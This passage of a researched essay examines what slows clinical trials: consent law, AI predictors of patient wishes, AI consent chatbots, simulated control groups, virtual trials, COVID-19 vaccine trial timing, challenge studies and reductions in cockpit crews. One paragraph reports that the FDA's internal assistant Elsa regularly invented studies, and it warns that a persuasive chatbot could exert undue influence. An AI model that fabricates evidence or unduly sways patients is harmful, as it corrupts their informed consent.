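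The World Medical Association, an international body of doctors, adopted the more flexible Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, which let a guardian consent for someone who legally could not. The declaration's first major revision, in 1975, emphasised informed consent, according to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*. The 2024 revision covers consent and also calls for community engagement and more attention to participants' vulnerability, according to the association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community*. Over sixty years, the declaration's provisions for involving participants have expanded, while trials have become slower and more expensive.

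Unlike the declaration, which is a professional code, the American rules are law. The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and separate FDA rules apply to trials of products the agency regulates. Under both, researchers may not involve anyone without the legally effective informed consent of that person or of a "legally authorized representative", as eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* and the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) show. The Common Rule also requires that people have enough opportunity to discuss the decision and that researchers minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence.

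These rules have two purposes. The first is to protect people from researchers who would harm them. Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Alabama while withholding treatment and misleading them about the study, and the scandal led Congress to pass the 1974 law behind today's rules. The second purpose is to let each person decide what happens to their own body, even when the risk is small. A machine that judged risks better than any patient could serve the first purpose but not the second, because only the person can exercise authority over their own body.

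The law is less strict than this second purpose suggests, because it allows a representative to consent for a participant. A trial involving a child can lawfully go ahead with a parent's consent, even though this is not the child's own consent. A legislature could in principle let a machine act as a patient's representative too.

### Research without consent

American law lets some research proceed without participants' consent. *Informed Consent FAQs*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists three routes: an exemption for the study, a waiver from the ethics committee that reviews it, and a waiver from the health secretary. Under an older version of the Common Rule, reproduced by LSU, a committee could waive consent if the study posed no more than minimal risk, did not harm participants' rights or welfare, and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate,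 researchers also had to inform participants afterwards. A study of thousands of old medical records might qualify, but a trial of an untested kidney medicine would not.

Emergency medicine needed a different exception because a patient whose heart has stopped can't consent, relatives may be far away, and the treatment is risky. *Research Without Consent* (2003) reports that a moratorium in the early 1990s essentially shut down American resuscitation research for almost four years. The moratorium ended in November 1996, when new federal rules took effect. The rules included what FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) calls a "narrow exception". eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* shows that the exception was still in force in August 2026.

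Researchers who use the exception must also consult the communities where they plan to work, file a separate application with the FDA and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* describes the last two requirements. The health department's parallel waiver excludes prisoners and pregnant women. By 2003 researchers had used the exception and the waiver only infrequently.

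The RAMPART trial, which Robert Silbergleit and colleagues published in 2012, did use the exception. Paramedics treated 893 patients whose seizures had lasted more than five minutes. They either injected one drug into a muscle or gave another through a vein, which is hard to find in a convulsing patient. Seizures had stopped by arrival at hospital, without further medication, in 73 percent of patients given the muscle injection and 63 percent of those given the drug through a vein. The trial would have been impossible if researchers had waited for consent, but they still had to test the drugs on hundreds of people having seizures.

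The moratorium shows that a strict consent requirement can stop a whole field. No machine can meet that requirement, but a state can relax it once the harm it causes is clear, as the rules that ended the moratorium show. Lawmakers relaxed it only for patients who could not answer and who might benefit directly. They would have to go much further to let trials enrol, without consent, people who could answer and might refuse.

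### Predicting what a patient would choose

Researchers could instead use an AI system to predict what the patient would say. Bioethicists have developed this idea mainly for treatment decisions about patients who can no longer decide for themselves. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical tool that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from the stated preferences of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's writing and past decisions.

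The best argument for these tools is that relatives often misjudge what patients want. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same questions about treatment, and found that the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. A dying patient's daughter may also be exhausted, or may confuse her own wishes with her father's. If a predictor were more accurate, its advice could bring her decision closer to what he would have wanted.

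One objection to predicting consent is that even a perfect prediction can't replace the person's own decision. She may refuse a trial that everyone expected her to join, and her refusal is final because it is hers. Another is that a statistical tool bases its prediction on a group she belongs to and may leave out her own reasons. The personalised version reduces this problem but relies on things she wrote when she was healthy, and people often see illness and disability differently once they live with them. These objections are stronger in research, because a trial imposes burdens partly for the benefit of future patients. The company that needs participants might also choose the predictor.

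These objections don't rule out a tool that advises a human representative, who is already guessing what the participant would want. They are much stronger against using a predictor for adults who can answer for themselves, where it would save very little time anyway. If explaining the kidney trial takes an hour per person, consent from two thousand volunteers takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one employee in a trial that lasts six years. A predictor would enrol many more people than asking would only if it enrolled people who would have refused.

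### AI in the consent conversation

AI could also take over explaining the trial and leave the decision to the participant. In 2023 Ziang Xiao and colleagues compared an AI chatbot with an ordinary consent form for an online study. People who used the chatbot read the information more thoroughly and felt more in control. The same year Hannah Decker and colleagues compared surgeons' consent documents for six common operations with a language model's, and judged the model's more readable and more complete. Jemima Allen and colleagues argued in 2024 that hospitals could ethically let such a system handle consent for surgery under certain conditions, partly because hospitals often leave this task to junior doctors who know the operation less well.

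This evidence supports using AI to inform people, but it has limits. The experiment with participants concerned an online study, and Decker's team compared documents without testing what patients understood. Neither shows how well a chatbot would explain an experimental drug to a frightened, seriously ill patient. AI tools can also make things up. FDA employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa, the agency's internal AI assistant, regularly invented studies, The Decoder reports. A made-up reassurance about side effects would undermine the participant's consent. A system that persuades too well could also exert the undue influence that the Common Rule requires researchers to minimise.

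### Simulated control groups

AI could also reduce the number of people a trial needs. Most large trials compare participants who take the drug with a control group who take a placebo or the usual treatment. The company Unlearn builds "digital twins", computer forecasts of how each participant's disease would develop if they were in the control group. Researchers can use these forecasts to account for some of the chance variation between participants, so a trial can produce an equally precise result with fewer people.

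The saving depends on how good the forecasts are. For a simple comparison of averages, the statistical uncertainty in the drug's estimated effect is proportional to

(1 − R²) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, n₁ is the number of people on the drug and n₂ is the number in the control group. Suppose a trial would normally need 1,000 people in each group. If the forecasts explain about a fifth of the variation, 650 controls are enough. That matches the reduction of around 35 percent that Swissinfo reports for Unlearn's work on Alzheimer's disease. The whole trial shrinks by less than a fifth, from 2,000 people to 1,650, and takes just as long for each participant.

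In some early trials, researchers give everyone the drug and compare the results with a simulated control group. But Unlearn's co-founder Jon Walsh says in TechTarget's *How digital twins are reshaping clinical trials* that digital twins are most powerful, and most acceptable to regulators, in ordinary randomised trials, where they do not replace participants. He has little reason to understate what the technology can do, because he sells it.

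Even a perfect simulated control group would remove only half the participants from a trial with two equal groups. A model can learn from the records of thousands of earlier patients who took placebos. But nobody has taken the new drug before its first trial, so simulating the treated group means predicting the effect the trial is meant to measure.

### Virtual trials against real results

Some companies try to make that prediction. *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story that appeared on KSL in October 2026, compared several forecasts with results. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, builds simulated patients who match a trial's entry criteria and tests a model of the drug on them. In July it had given Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known, and by October it had been right about five of six. The story also included its forecast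 that litifilimab would fail in systemic lupus. In December, Biogen (2026) announced that both lupus trials of the drug had missed their main goals.

| Drug and condition | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, a rare muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Missed its goal |
| Moderna and Merck's vaccine, melanoma | Success | Success |
| Wainua, heart disease | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
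| Ziltivekimab, heart disease | Failure in its first trial | Failure |
| Vaxcyte's vaccine, pneumococcal disease | Success | Success |
| Pelacarsen, heart attack and stroke | Success | No reduction in risk |
| Litifilimab, systemic lupus | Failure in both trials | Failure in both trials |

Someone tossing a coin would get at least six of seven right about one time in sixteen, so the record is encouraging but short. An expert would also do better than a coin. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel called systemic lupus "historically" a very tough disease for drug developers, so predicting failure there was fairly safe. The del-desiran forecast is more impressive, because the drug's maker, Novartis, had expected peak sales of five billion dollars a year, and its shares fell 11 percent when the trial missed its goal.

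A yes-or-no forecast also leaves out much of what Biogen's results show. Litifilimab succeeded in the skin form of lupus. In the systemic form, the results numerically favoured the drug, but patients on placebo improved more than in the earlier trial. BioinvestGPT had called the drug "suboptimal" for patients with systemic lupus. That may be right, but a correct forecast of failure does not prove that the simulation captured the reason.

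The company's co-founder, Bragi Lovetrue, said the simulation of pelacarsen went wrong because it ignored inherited differences in the size of the particle that the drug targets. The company found the mistake through an analysis after the human trial had failed.

A forecast can be good enough to choose which drugs to test and still far too weak to replace the test. Regulators approve about 12 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials. Suppose a simulation were right five times in six, for good drugs and bad ones alike. It would pass 10 of the 12 good drugs and about 15 of the 88 bad ones. If companies then tested only those 25 in people, about 40 percent would succeed instead of 12 percent, and the same clinics and volunteers could deliver more than three times as many new medicines. If a regulator approved all 25 without human trials, most of the new medicines on the market would be failures.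 (The example treats every unapproved drug as a bad one, although companies drop some for commercial reasons.)

Better screening would therefore raise throughput a great deal, but each successful medicine would still take as long to test. Screening would also spare many people from taking part in trials of drugs that fail. Swissinfo cites a study which found that about 184,000 people took part in trials of 235 Alzheimer's drug candidates from 1995 to 2021, and that 95 percent of the candidates failed to win approval. But Thomas Clozel, who runs the AI biology company Owkin, told Swissinfo that scientists still have little idea why people develop the disease. The diseases where trials fail most often may be the ones where models have the least knowledge to learn from.

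Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, another simulation company, says that human trials will always be necessary. He also expects that within a few years it will become unethical to put patients through a trial that will most likely fail. If ethics committees agree, a poor forecast could stop a trial before anyone asks for volunteers. Some good drugs would then never reach patients, including 2 of the 12 in the example above.

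### From animal tests to human tests

For decades, US law listed animal tests among the evidence a company needed before it could try a new drug on people. In December 2022 Congress removed that requirement and allowed alternatives such as computer models and human cells grown on chips. The FDA followed in April 2025 with a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies and some other treatments. Draft guidance in December 2025 and May 2026 then reduced animal safety studies for antibodies and some cancer drugs, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). Companies can still test on animals, and many do.

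The change was possible because animal tests were only ever a way to predict how people would respond. They were often a poor guide, since most drugs that fail in human trials had passed them. A replacement needs only to predict human responses at least as well, and the human trial that follows will catch many of its mistakes.

If a computer model replaced the last human trial before a drug's approval and was wrong, the mistake would show up only in the first patients to receive the drug. Those patients would in effect be test subjects, though they might never have agreed to an experiment. The models are also trained on results from human trials, so ending the trials would cut off the data that could correct the models.

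The requirement for human trials is partly legal, and regulators have begun to loosen it. In February 2026 the FDA moved from requiring two large, well-controlled trials to requiring one in many cases, as BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials* reports. For a drug like litifilimab, whose two systemic lupus trials measured the same outcome at 52 weeks, a single trial could need about half the participants, but it would take just as long to reach its main result.

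Running fewer trials can leave conflicting results undiscovered. In November 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb reported two late-stage trials of the lupus drug Sotyktu, and one succeeded while the other fell short of statistical significance. If the company had run only one trial, it might have seen either result and would not have known that a second could contradict it.

The FDA's other measures mostly deal with the work around the participants. *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (FDA, 2026) covers development from the first application to the last trials, and one proposed pilot would cut up to a year from the early stages. In September 2026 the health department launched an experimental project to cut the time and cost of trials (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*). A federal health official told Reuters that new measures announced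 around then could help create a path for predictive AI in drug development. In Europe, the European Medicines Agency has signalled openness to digital twins in trials for rare diseases. None of these steps allows a simulation to replace the people who receive the drug.

Regulators accept much less human testing when earlier trials have already answered the question. Since 1984, American companies have been able to sell generic copies of approved drugs without repeating the large trials. They usually first show in a small group of volunteers that the copy reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. As models improve, regulators might extend this approach to drugs that closely resemble approved ones. But the first drug to attack a disease in a new way has no earlier trials of similar drugs to rely on, and large medical advances often come from such drugs.

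## Capacity and waiting time in the COVID-19 vaccine trials

In 2020 the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech tested a COVID-19 vaccine made from messenger RNA. No regulator had ever licensed a vaccine of this type, so the companies could not rely on earlier trials of similar products. But they had money, eager volunteers and a regulator in a hurry. Their trial is a good guide to how fast human testing can go when almost everything it needs is in ample supply.

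The first participant in Pfizer and BioNTech's trial made their first visit on 29 April 2020, according to the companies' *Interim Report*. The main stage began on 27 July, and by 14 November it had randomly assigned about 43,500 people to receive two injections, 21 days apart, of either the vaccine or a salt-water placebo. The FDA's (2020) briefing document for its outside advisers reports that, from a week after the second dose, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19, an efficacy of 95 percent. The companies applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November, the advisers met on 10 December, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day, about seven and a half months after the first visit.

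### Two months of follow-up

In October 2020 the FDA told vaccine makers that it wanted a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half the participants had to be followed for that long. Krause and Gruber, who worked at the FDA, explained the choice in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020). Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and two months leaves time to notice them. The first antibodies also peak within about a month, so the results of a shorter trial might reflect a brief response rather than lasting protection. Two months was already a compromise, because the FDA usually asks for six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for emergency use.

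New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that the guidance made it unlikely that the FDA would clear any vaccine before the presidential election in November. In an FDA (2020) statement, Peter Marks, who ran the agency's vaccine centre, said that openness about the criteria was critical to public confidence. The wait therefore served legitimacy, but it also had a biological basis, since side effects would have taken weeks to appear even if nobody had cared about public confidence.

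The two-month follow-up rule probably delayed Pfizer's application by no more than a few weeks. On 4 November the trial had 94 cases, and median follow-up was slightly under two months. Ten days later it had 170 cases, and 50.6 percent of the vaccine recipients in the main safety group had passed two months. That group included only the 37,586 participants who had enrolled by 9 October, and the FDA accepted the analysis. About 14,000 people had joined the trial months after the first 30,000. They helped it collect cases faster but pulled the median follow-up for the whole trial below two months.

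### How long it takes to collect the cases

A vaccine trial ends its main count when enough participants have fallen ill for statisticians to compare the groups. Suppose N people join two equal groups, a is the share of unvaccinated people who fall ill each day, and v is the vaccine's efficacy. The placebo group then produces a × N/2 cases a day and the vaccine group a × (1 − v) × N/2. Together they produce N × a × (1 − v/2), so the time needed to collect E cases is about

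T = E / (N × a × (1 − v/2))

The planning assumptions in Pfizer's trial protocol are a fair test of the formula because the company chose them before it knew the result. Pfizer wanted 164 cases from 35,200 usable participants. It assumed that 1.3 percent of unvaccinated people would fall ill in a year and that the vaccine would be 60 percent effective. With these numbers, the formula gives 0.51 years, and Pfizer allowed six months in the protocol.

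Illness turned out to be more than five times as common as expected. The placebo group had 162 cases in 2,222 person-years, or about 0.0002 per person per day. With some 35,000 people at risk and an efficacy of 95 percent, 170 cases should take 46 days. This is an average, because cases came slowly at first and then much faster as infections rose and more participants completed their doses. The high infection rate that autumn harmed the public but shortened the trial's wait by more than four months.

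Doubling the number of participants halves only this term. The second dose still comes 21 days after the first, the count starts a week later to give the immune system time to respond, and two months of follow-up end around day 81. The table shows an idealised trial in which everybody enrols on the same day.

| Participants at risk | Days to collect 170 cases | Day the count is complete | Earliest day to apply |
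|---|---|---|---|
| 17,500 | 93 | 121 | 121 |
| 35,000 | 46 | 74 | 81 |
| 70,000 | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| 350,000 | 5 | 33 | 81 |

Pfizer's trial was already close to the size beyond which adding volunteers no longer shortens the wait. Requiring fewer cases would not have shortened it much either, because the FDA also wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group. Pfizer's briefing document reports that 9 of the 275 cases in the placebo group after the first dose were severe. At that ratio, there would be about 150 non-severe cases for every five severe ones.

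Some of the wait for data also came after authorisation. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* notes that no data beyond two months were available when regulators first authorised the vaccine. Efficacy then declined gradually, although protection against severe disease remained high. Pfizer had planned to follow participants for about two years, but a long blinded comparison became impossible once people on placebo could get the vaccine, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*. Authorising early was surely right in a pandemic that had already killed 1.5 million people, but it meant that millions took the vaccine before anyone knew how long it would protect them.

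### Volunteers for a hundred times as many drugs

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects throughput with latency. In any steady system,

people enrolled at one time = people starting per year × years each person stays

Final-stage trials for osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, according to Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. If two such trials began each year, each following 13,000 people for four years, about 104,000 people would be enrolled at any moment. Testing a hundred times as many drug candidates would require 10.4 million people, roughly the number of Americans who have the disease. All of them would have to consent, and the trials would need a new group every four years.

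Nobody would run the trials that way. Simulated patients could rule out many weak candidates first, and several drugs could share a control group. But the law also shows why shorter trials are so valuable. They raise throughput as well as reducing latency, because if the pool of willing patients is fixed, cutting each person's stay from four years to one lets four times as many trials run.

Vaccine trials can recruit healthy people, a far larger pool, but each successful vaccine makes the next trial harder. Fewer people catch the disease, so a falls and T rises, and volunteers have less reason to risk getting a placebo when a working vaccine is available. Krause and Gruber warned that testing possibly better COVID-19 vaccines would depend on keeping placebo groups going.

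### When each trial must inform the next

Waiting time slows progress most when researchers must see how one drug works in people before designing the next. Suppose they can improve a treatment by 20 percent after each round of testing. Over twenty years, five four-year rounds would make the treatment 2.5 times as good, while twenty one-year rounds would make it 38 times as good. Testing a hundred candidates side by side in each four-year round would help researchers pick a better one, but they could still learn from the results only five times.

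Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* puts the average clinical stage at 10.5 years, so fewer than two full rounds fit in twenty years. But researchers do not always have to wait for a full round. Teslo distinguishes large validation trials, which check whether a drug works, from small early trials, which are mainly for learning. The early trials finish fairly quickly and could provide most of the feedback a designer needs.

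The Pfizer vaccine hardly needed such a loop. Research on two earlier coronaviruses had already shown that antibodies to the spike protein could stop the virus from binding to cells, so the designers knew what to target. They tested two candidates in the first phase and chose one, which worked. If it had failed in November 2020, the companies would have needed months to test a successor. Alzheimer's disease, whose cause is still unclear, is closer to the case where delays from successive trials add up.

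### Overlapping phases, early production and shared trials

Drug companies usually finish one phase, study the results, raise money and then plan the next. Pfizer put all three phases under a single protocol. The first phase tested two candidates at several doses in small groups, and the main stage started less than three months after the first visit. The 360 people in the second phase also counted towards the third. Some animal work, including a study of reproduction in rats, was still going on when the company applied. Overlapping the work removed the gaps between phases but did not shorten the waiting within them. It also exposed tens of thousands of people before the early participants had been watched for long, and independent monitors checked at least weekly for signs that the vaccine was making the disease worse.

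Manufacturers also produced doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay 1.95 billion dollars for the first 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them. Because doses were ready, vaccination outside the trial began three days after authorisation, without months of waiting for production. The doses would have been worthless if the vaccine had failed. Governments will rarely take that risk on an ordinary drug, though general AI and robots could make early production much cheaper.

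In March 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial began testing treatments for people already in hospital with COVID-19. In June it reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. Ordinary hospital staff enrolled patients with short forms, and several treatments shared one control group. Testing five treatments this way takes six groups of patients, while five separate trials would need ten. The researchers checked whether each patient was alive after 28 days, and better organisation could not have shortened that wait. A health service could copy this design for many diseases without AI, so part of today's delay has little to do with intelligence or consent.

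### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that predicts a benefit before it appears. Bone density, for example, can stand in for fractures. Unlike extra volunteers, a good surrogate shortens the wait inside the trial. After the first COVID-19 trials linked antibodies to protection, regulators in 2022 cleared updated vaccines largely on evidence about immune responses. This evidence takes weeks to gather and doesn't require counting infections.

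A drug may improve a surrogate measurement without helping the patient. In 1990 Lawrence Riggs and colleagues reported a four-year trial of fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis. Fluoride raised the density of the women's spines by about a third, but the new bone was weak. Women who took fluoride had no significant reduction in spinal fractures and had more fractures elsewhere. A surrogate is therefore only as reliable as the trials that have measured both it and the outcome, and a drug that works in a new way can break the link between the two.

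Teslo describes a twelve-year effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. She says it took that long because of scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process, not a lack of scientific ability. AI could search pooled trial data for better markers, but somebody has to make companies pool their data.

Whether a surrogate exists also affects which diseases attract investment. According to a 2015 study that Teslo cites, the FDA accepts short-term surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and private research investment was 112 percent higher in blood cancers. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 84 percent of final-stage trials, against an average of 58 percent, because experiments on rats predict the human result unusually well. Yet investors have not returned, and only two candidates remain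 in late development, because proving that a drug prevents fractures costs 500 million to a billion dollars.

### Deliberate infection

Researchers can also shorten the wait for enough cases by raising a, the daily infection rate. The surest way is a human challenge trial, in which they give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose all of them to the virus. At the infection rate in Pfizer's trial, a hundred people would produce about one case every three months. If half of an unprotected group catches the virus on exposure, researchers could distinguish a 95 percent effective vaccine from a placebo within weeks, using the same number of people.

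*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed such studies in March 2020, using healthy volunteers aged roughly 20 to 45 who lived where they were likely to catch the virus anyway. The British government commissioned a challenge study early that year, but the first volunteers did not start until March 2021, three months after vaccination had begun. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* calls it the only challenge study set up and run during a pandemic.

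The researchers put a small dose of virus into the noses of 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 and kept them in quarantine for at least 14 days. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that 18 of the 34 whose results counted developed a sustained infection. Most of them had mild symptoms and none became seriously ill. The study was designed to find a safe dose and observe the infection from its first hours, and it tested no vaccine. A programme that grew out of it aims to test new vaccines and check which immune markers predict protection. This work could supply better surrogates.

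Even if it had been ready in time, a challenge trial could not have replaced the large one. Tests on young, healthy volunteers show little about how well a vaccine protects old people or prevents severe disease. Small trials also miss rare harms. According to Pfizer's protocol, a side effect that affects one person in 5,000 has about a 1 percent chance of appearing among 45 vaccinated people, and a 95 percent chance among 15,000. A large group would still have needed two months of safety follow-up. Deliberate infection would have saved the most time if the virus had been rare, as it was in many places in the summer of 2020.

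The ethical dispute was about whether consent is enough. Supporters pointed out that society lets people donate a kidney to a stranger or fight fires, and that tens of thousands of people had registered as willing to be infected. Opponents replied that in early 2020 there was no reliable treatment if a volunteer became very ill, and that researchers could not explain long-term risks that were still unknown. They also feared that one death would damage trust in vaccines generally. The Nuremberg Code partly supports the opponents, because besides consent it requires researchers to avoid experiments that they expect to kill or disable.

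*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* followed the volunteers for a year and found that those who had caught the virus did slightly worse on cognitive tests than those who had not, although none reported lasting problems. The finding is tentative because the groups were tiny, but opponents had said volunteers could not weigh this kind of risk in advance. Supporters had argued that volunteers would probably have caught the virus anyway. That argument was much stronger in March 2020 than in 2021, when young people in Britain could expect a vaccine within months, and a society facing a deadlier disease might reasonably decide differently. Scientists and officials held these studies back out of caution, although there were always enough volunteers.

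### Whether a trial could take one year

In an interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that most clinical trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei then speculated that trials will become much faster as AI designs better drugs, and might take one year. Teslo replied in the magazine Asimov Press in February 2026 that Amodei had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if a drug is certain to work, its trial still has to show a benefit, and disability, organ failure or death may take years to occur.

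Osteoporosis trials support her view, since they nearly always succeed and still last for years. But the size of the drug's benefit matters too, as well as success and speed. By a standard approximation, a trial that counts events needs about 42 / (ln(1 − v))² events for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect. Putting that number into the earlier formula gives the results below for a drug against fractures. They assume that 2 percent of untreated patients break a bone each year, which is an invented figure.

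| Share of fractures prevented | Fractures needed | Time with 13,000 patients | Time with 1,300 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 507 | 2.2 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 87 | 5 months | 4.5 years |
| 80% | 16 | 5 weeks | 1 year |

So if AI produced drugs that worked dramatically better, rather than drugs that were just more likely to work a little, Amodei's one year would be reasonable even for some slow diseases, with a tenth of the patients. Teslo mentions in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. She treats this as an exception, but it could become common with much better drugs. We don't know whether AI can produce such drugs. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reports that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market.

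Some of her other obstacles look temporary. General AI could do or speed up the work of recruiting patients at ten sites, shipping refrigerated vials and satisfying unclear regulations. A reader commenting on Asimov Press argued that Amodei has in mind a system as capable as the best researchers, which might find faster sources of data than trials, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. That is possible, but Teslo points out that such models, like today's simulated patients, would need data from human trials. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) adds that the FDA does not count even a sophisticated prediction as evidence that a drug helps patients.

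Her strongest point is that biological effects take time. The table assumes that the drug works from the first day, but bone takes months to rebuild, and harm can take even longer to appear. Bisphosphonates, a common class of osteoporosis drugs, occasionally cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone, mostly after several years of use, so a one-year trial would have missed them however many patients it enrolled. Regulators could approve such a drug after a year and keep monitoring it, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines, if they were willing to let early patients bear the remaining risk. That is easier to defend for a drug that treats a fatal cancer than for a pill that healthy people take for decades. An anti-ageing drug would be the hardest case, because a one-year trial could show a change in some marker, but only decades of follow-up could show whether people who took it lived longer.

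## Aircraft cockpits, driverless taxis and the required human operator

A machine can run a lift, drive a taxi and do much of the work of flying an airliner, whereas nobody can take a trial drug on a volunteer's behalf. When people still do these jobs, the reason is a law, a union contract, customers' wishes or a gap in the technology, and all of these can change. The jobs belong to the adoption stage of the innovation pipeline.

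### From five people in the cockpit to two

In the 1940s and 1950s a long-distance airliner could have a cockpit crew of five: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. The radio operator became unnecessary once pilots could talk to controllers by long-range voice radio instead of Morse code. The navigator worked out the aircraft's position from stars and radio signals. In the 1960s and 1970s navigators were replaced by Doppler radar and then by inertial navigation, which tracks position by measuring the aircraft's acceleration. The flight engineer managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Automatic controls took over most of that work, but airlines, unions and regulators argued for more than thirty years about whether to keep the flight engineer.

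*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the history of the dispute. In 1948, after a series of accidents, US regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner heavier than 80,000 pounds. The rule covered the DC-6, although its manufacturer had designed the cockpit for two. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test, under which a manufacturer has to show that its proposed crew can fly the aircraft safely. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

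The law no longer required a third person in the cockpit, but many 737s still flew with one because the pilots' unions insisted. *Aviation's Safeguard*, from the Air Line Pilots Association, attributes the third seat on early 737s partly to the union's own policy. In 1970 arbitrators ordered United Airlines to keep three people in the cockpit for the length of its next union contract, and three smaller airlines followed. Another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly with two because it operated in light traffic and good weather. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and accepted the cut only in 1979. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United flew its 737s with three until 1981, thirteen years after it received the first one.

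The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9 that the FAA approved for two pilots in August 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that the government averted a walkout in March 1981 by agreeing to appoint a task force. President Reagan chose a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general, who had 120 days for the work. They rode in cockpits, tried a simulator, held ten days of public hearings and had independent experts review the accident data.

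Boeing's study had found that jets with two-person crews had the better safety record, while a critic at Western Airlines reclassified the accidents and found the opposite. The task force compiled its own data and judged the two-person record at least as good as the three-person one. Two-person jets already made 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures, and American airlines had completed more than four million passenger flights in 1980 without a fatal accident. The three experts all concluded that safety did not justify a third person on the DC-9-80, or on the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, then in development. They agreed with the union that crews faced too many distractions, but thought airlines should remove the distractions instead of adding a person to cope with them.

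The union had bargained for an independent verdict, so it was in a weak position to reject one. The task force could also draw on about fifteen years of airline flights in jets with two-person crews. The task force noticed that individual pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

### Why the second pilot remains

European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet and any commercial airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed two ways to use fewer. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot sleeps during the cruise while the other flies alone, so a long flight that now carries three or four pilots might need only two. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole way. The manufacturers argue that automation already handles most of the cruise, and that better systems, procedures and training could make up for the absent pilot.

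The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to test whether this would be as safe as flying with two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the result for the first proposal. The researchers listed what a crew does in situations such as turbulence, engine failure and a security threat, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published studies, industry interviews, a large survey and two experiments in realistic simulators. In one concept they tested, a pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes at a time.

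They could not show that having one pilot fly while the other rests is as safe as having two in the cockpit, for several reasons. When two pilots sit together and one falls ill or loses concentration, the other notices on average within about 90 seconds. Cameras and heart monitors are less reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. A pilot who has just woken can think poorly for up to 35 minutes. The test procedure kept the waking pilot out of decisions for the first 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to obey when something had gone wrong. A pilot alone also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error was discovered only when the second pilot returned. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots need one about every two hours.

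The study does not rule out a better design. Few pilots took part in the sleep experiment, and the crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest, although the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The researchers could not judge how well manufacturers' planned systems would work because the manufacturers had not supplied details. They concluded that nobody can yet demonstrate equal safety, but they did not show that the idea is unsafe. They also expected little economic gain, but only because they assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same.

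The unions make a similar but firmer case. ALPA argues that workload rises and safety falls when fewer people fly, especially when something unusual happens, and that two pilots side by side can coordinate with a nod. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, told the UN aviation agency's assembly that automation can help two pilots but cannot make up for a missing one without compromising safety, and it listed security among the risks. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit locked the captain out and deliberately crashed, killing 150 people. Letting one pilot sleep would leave the other alone for hours on every long flight.

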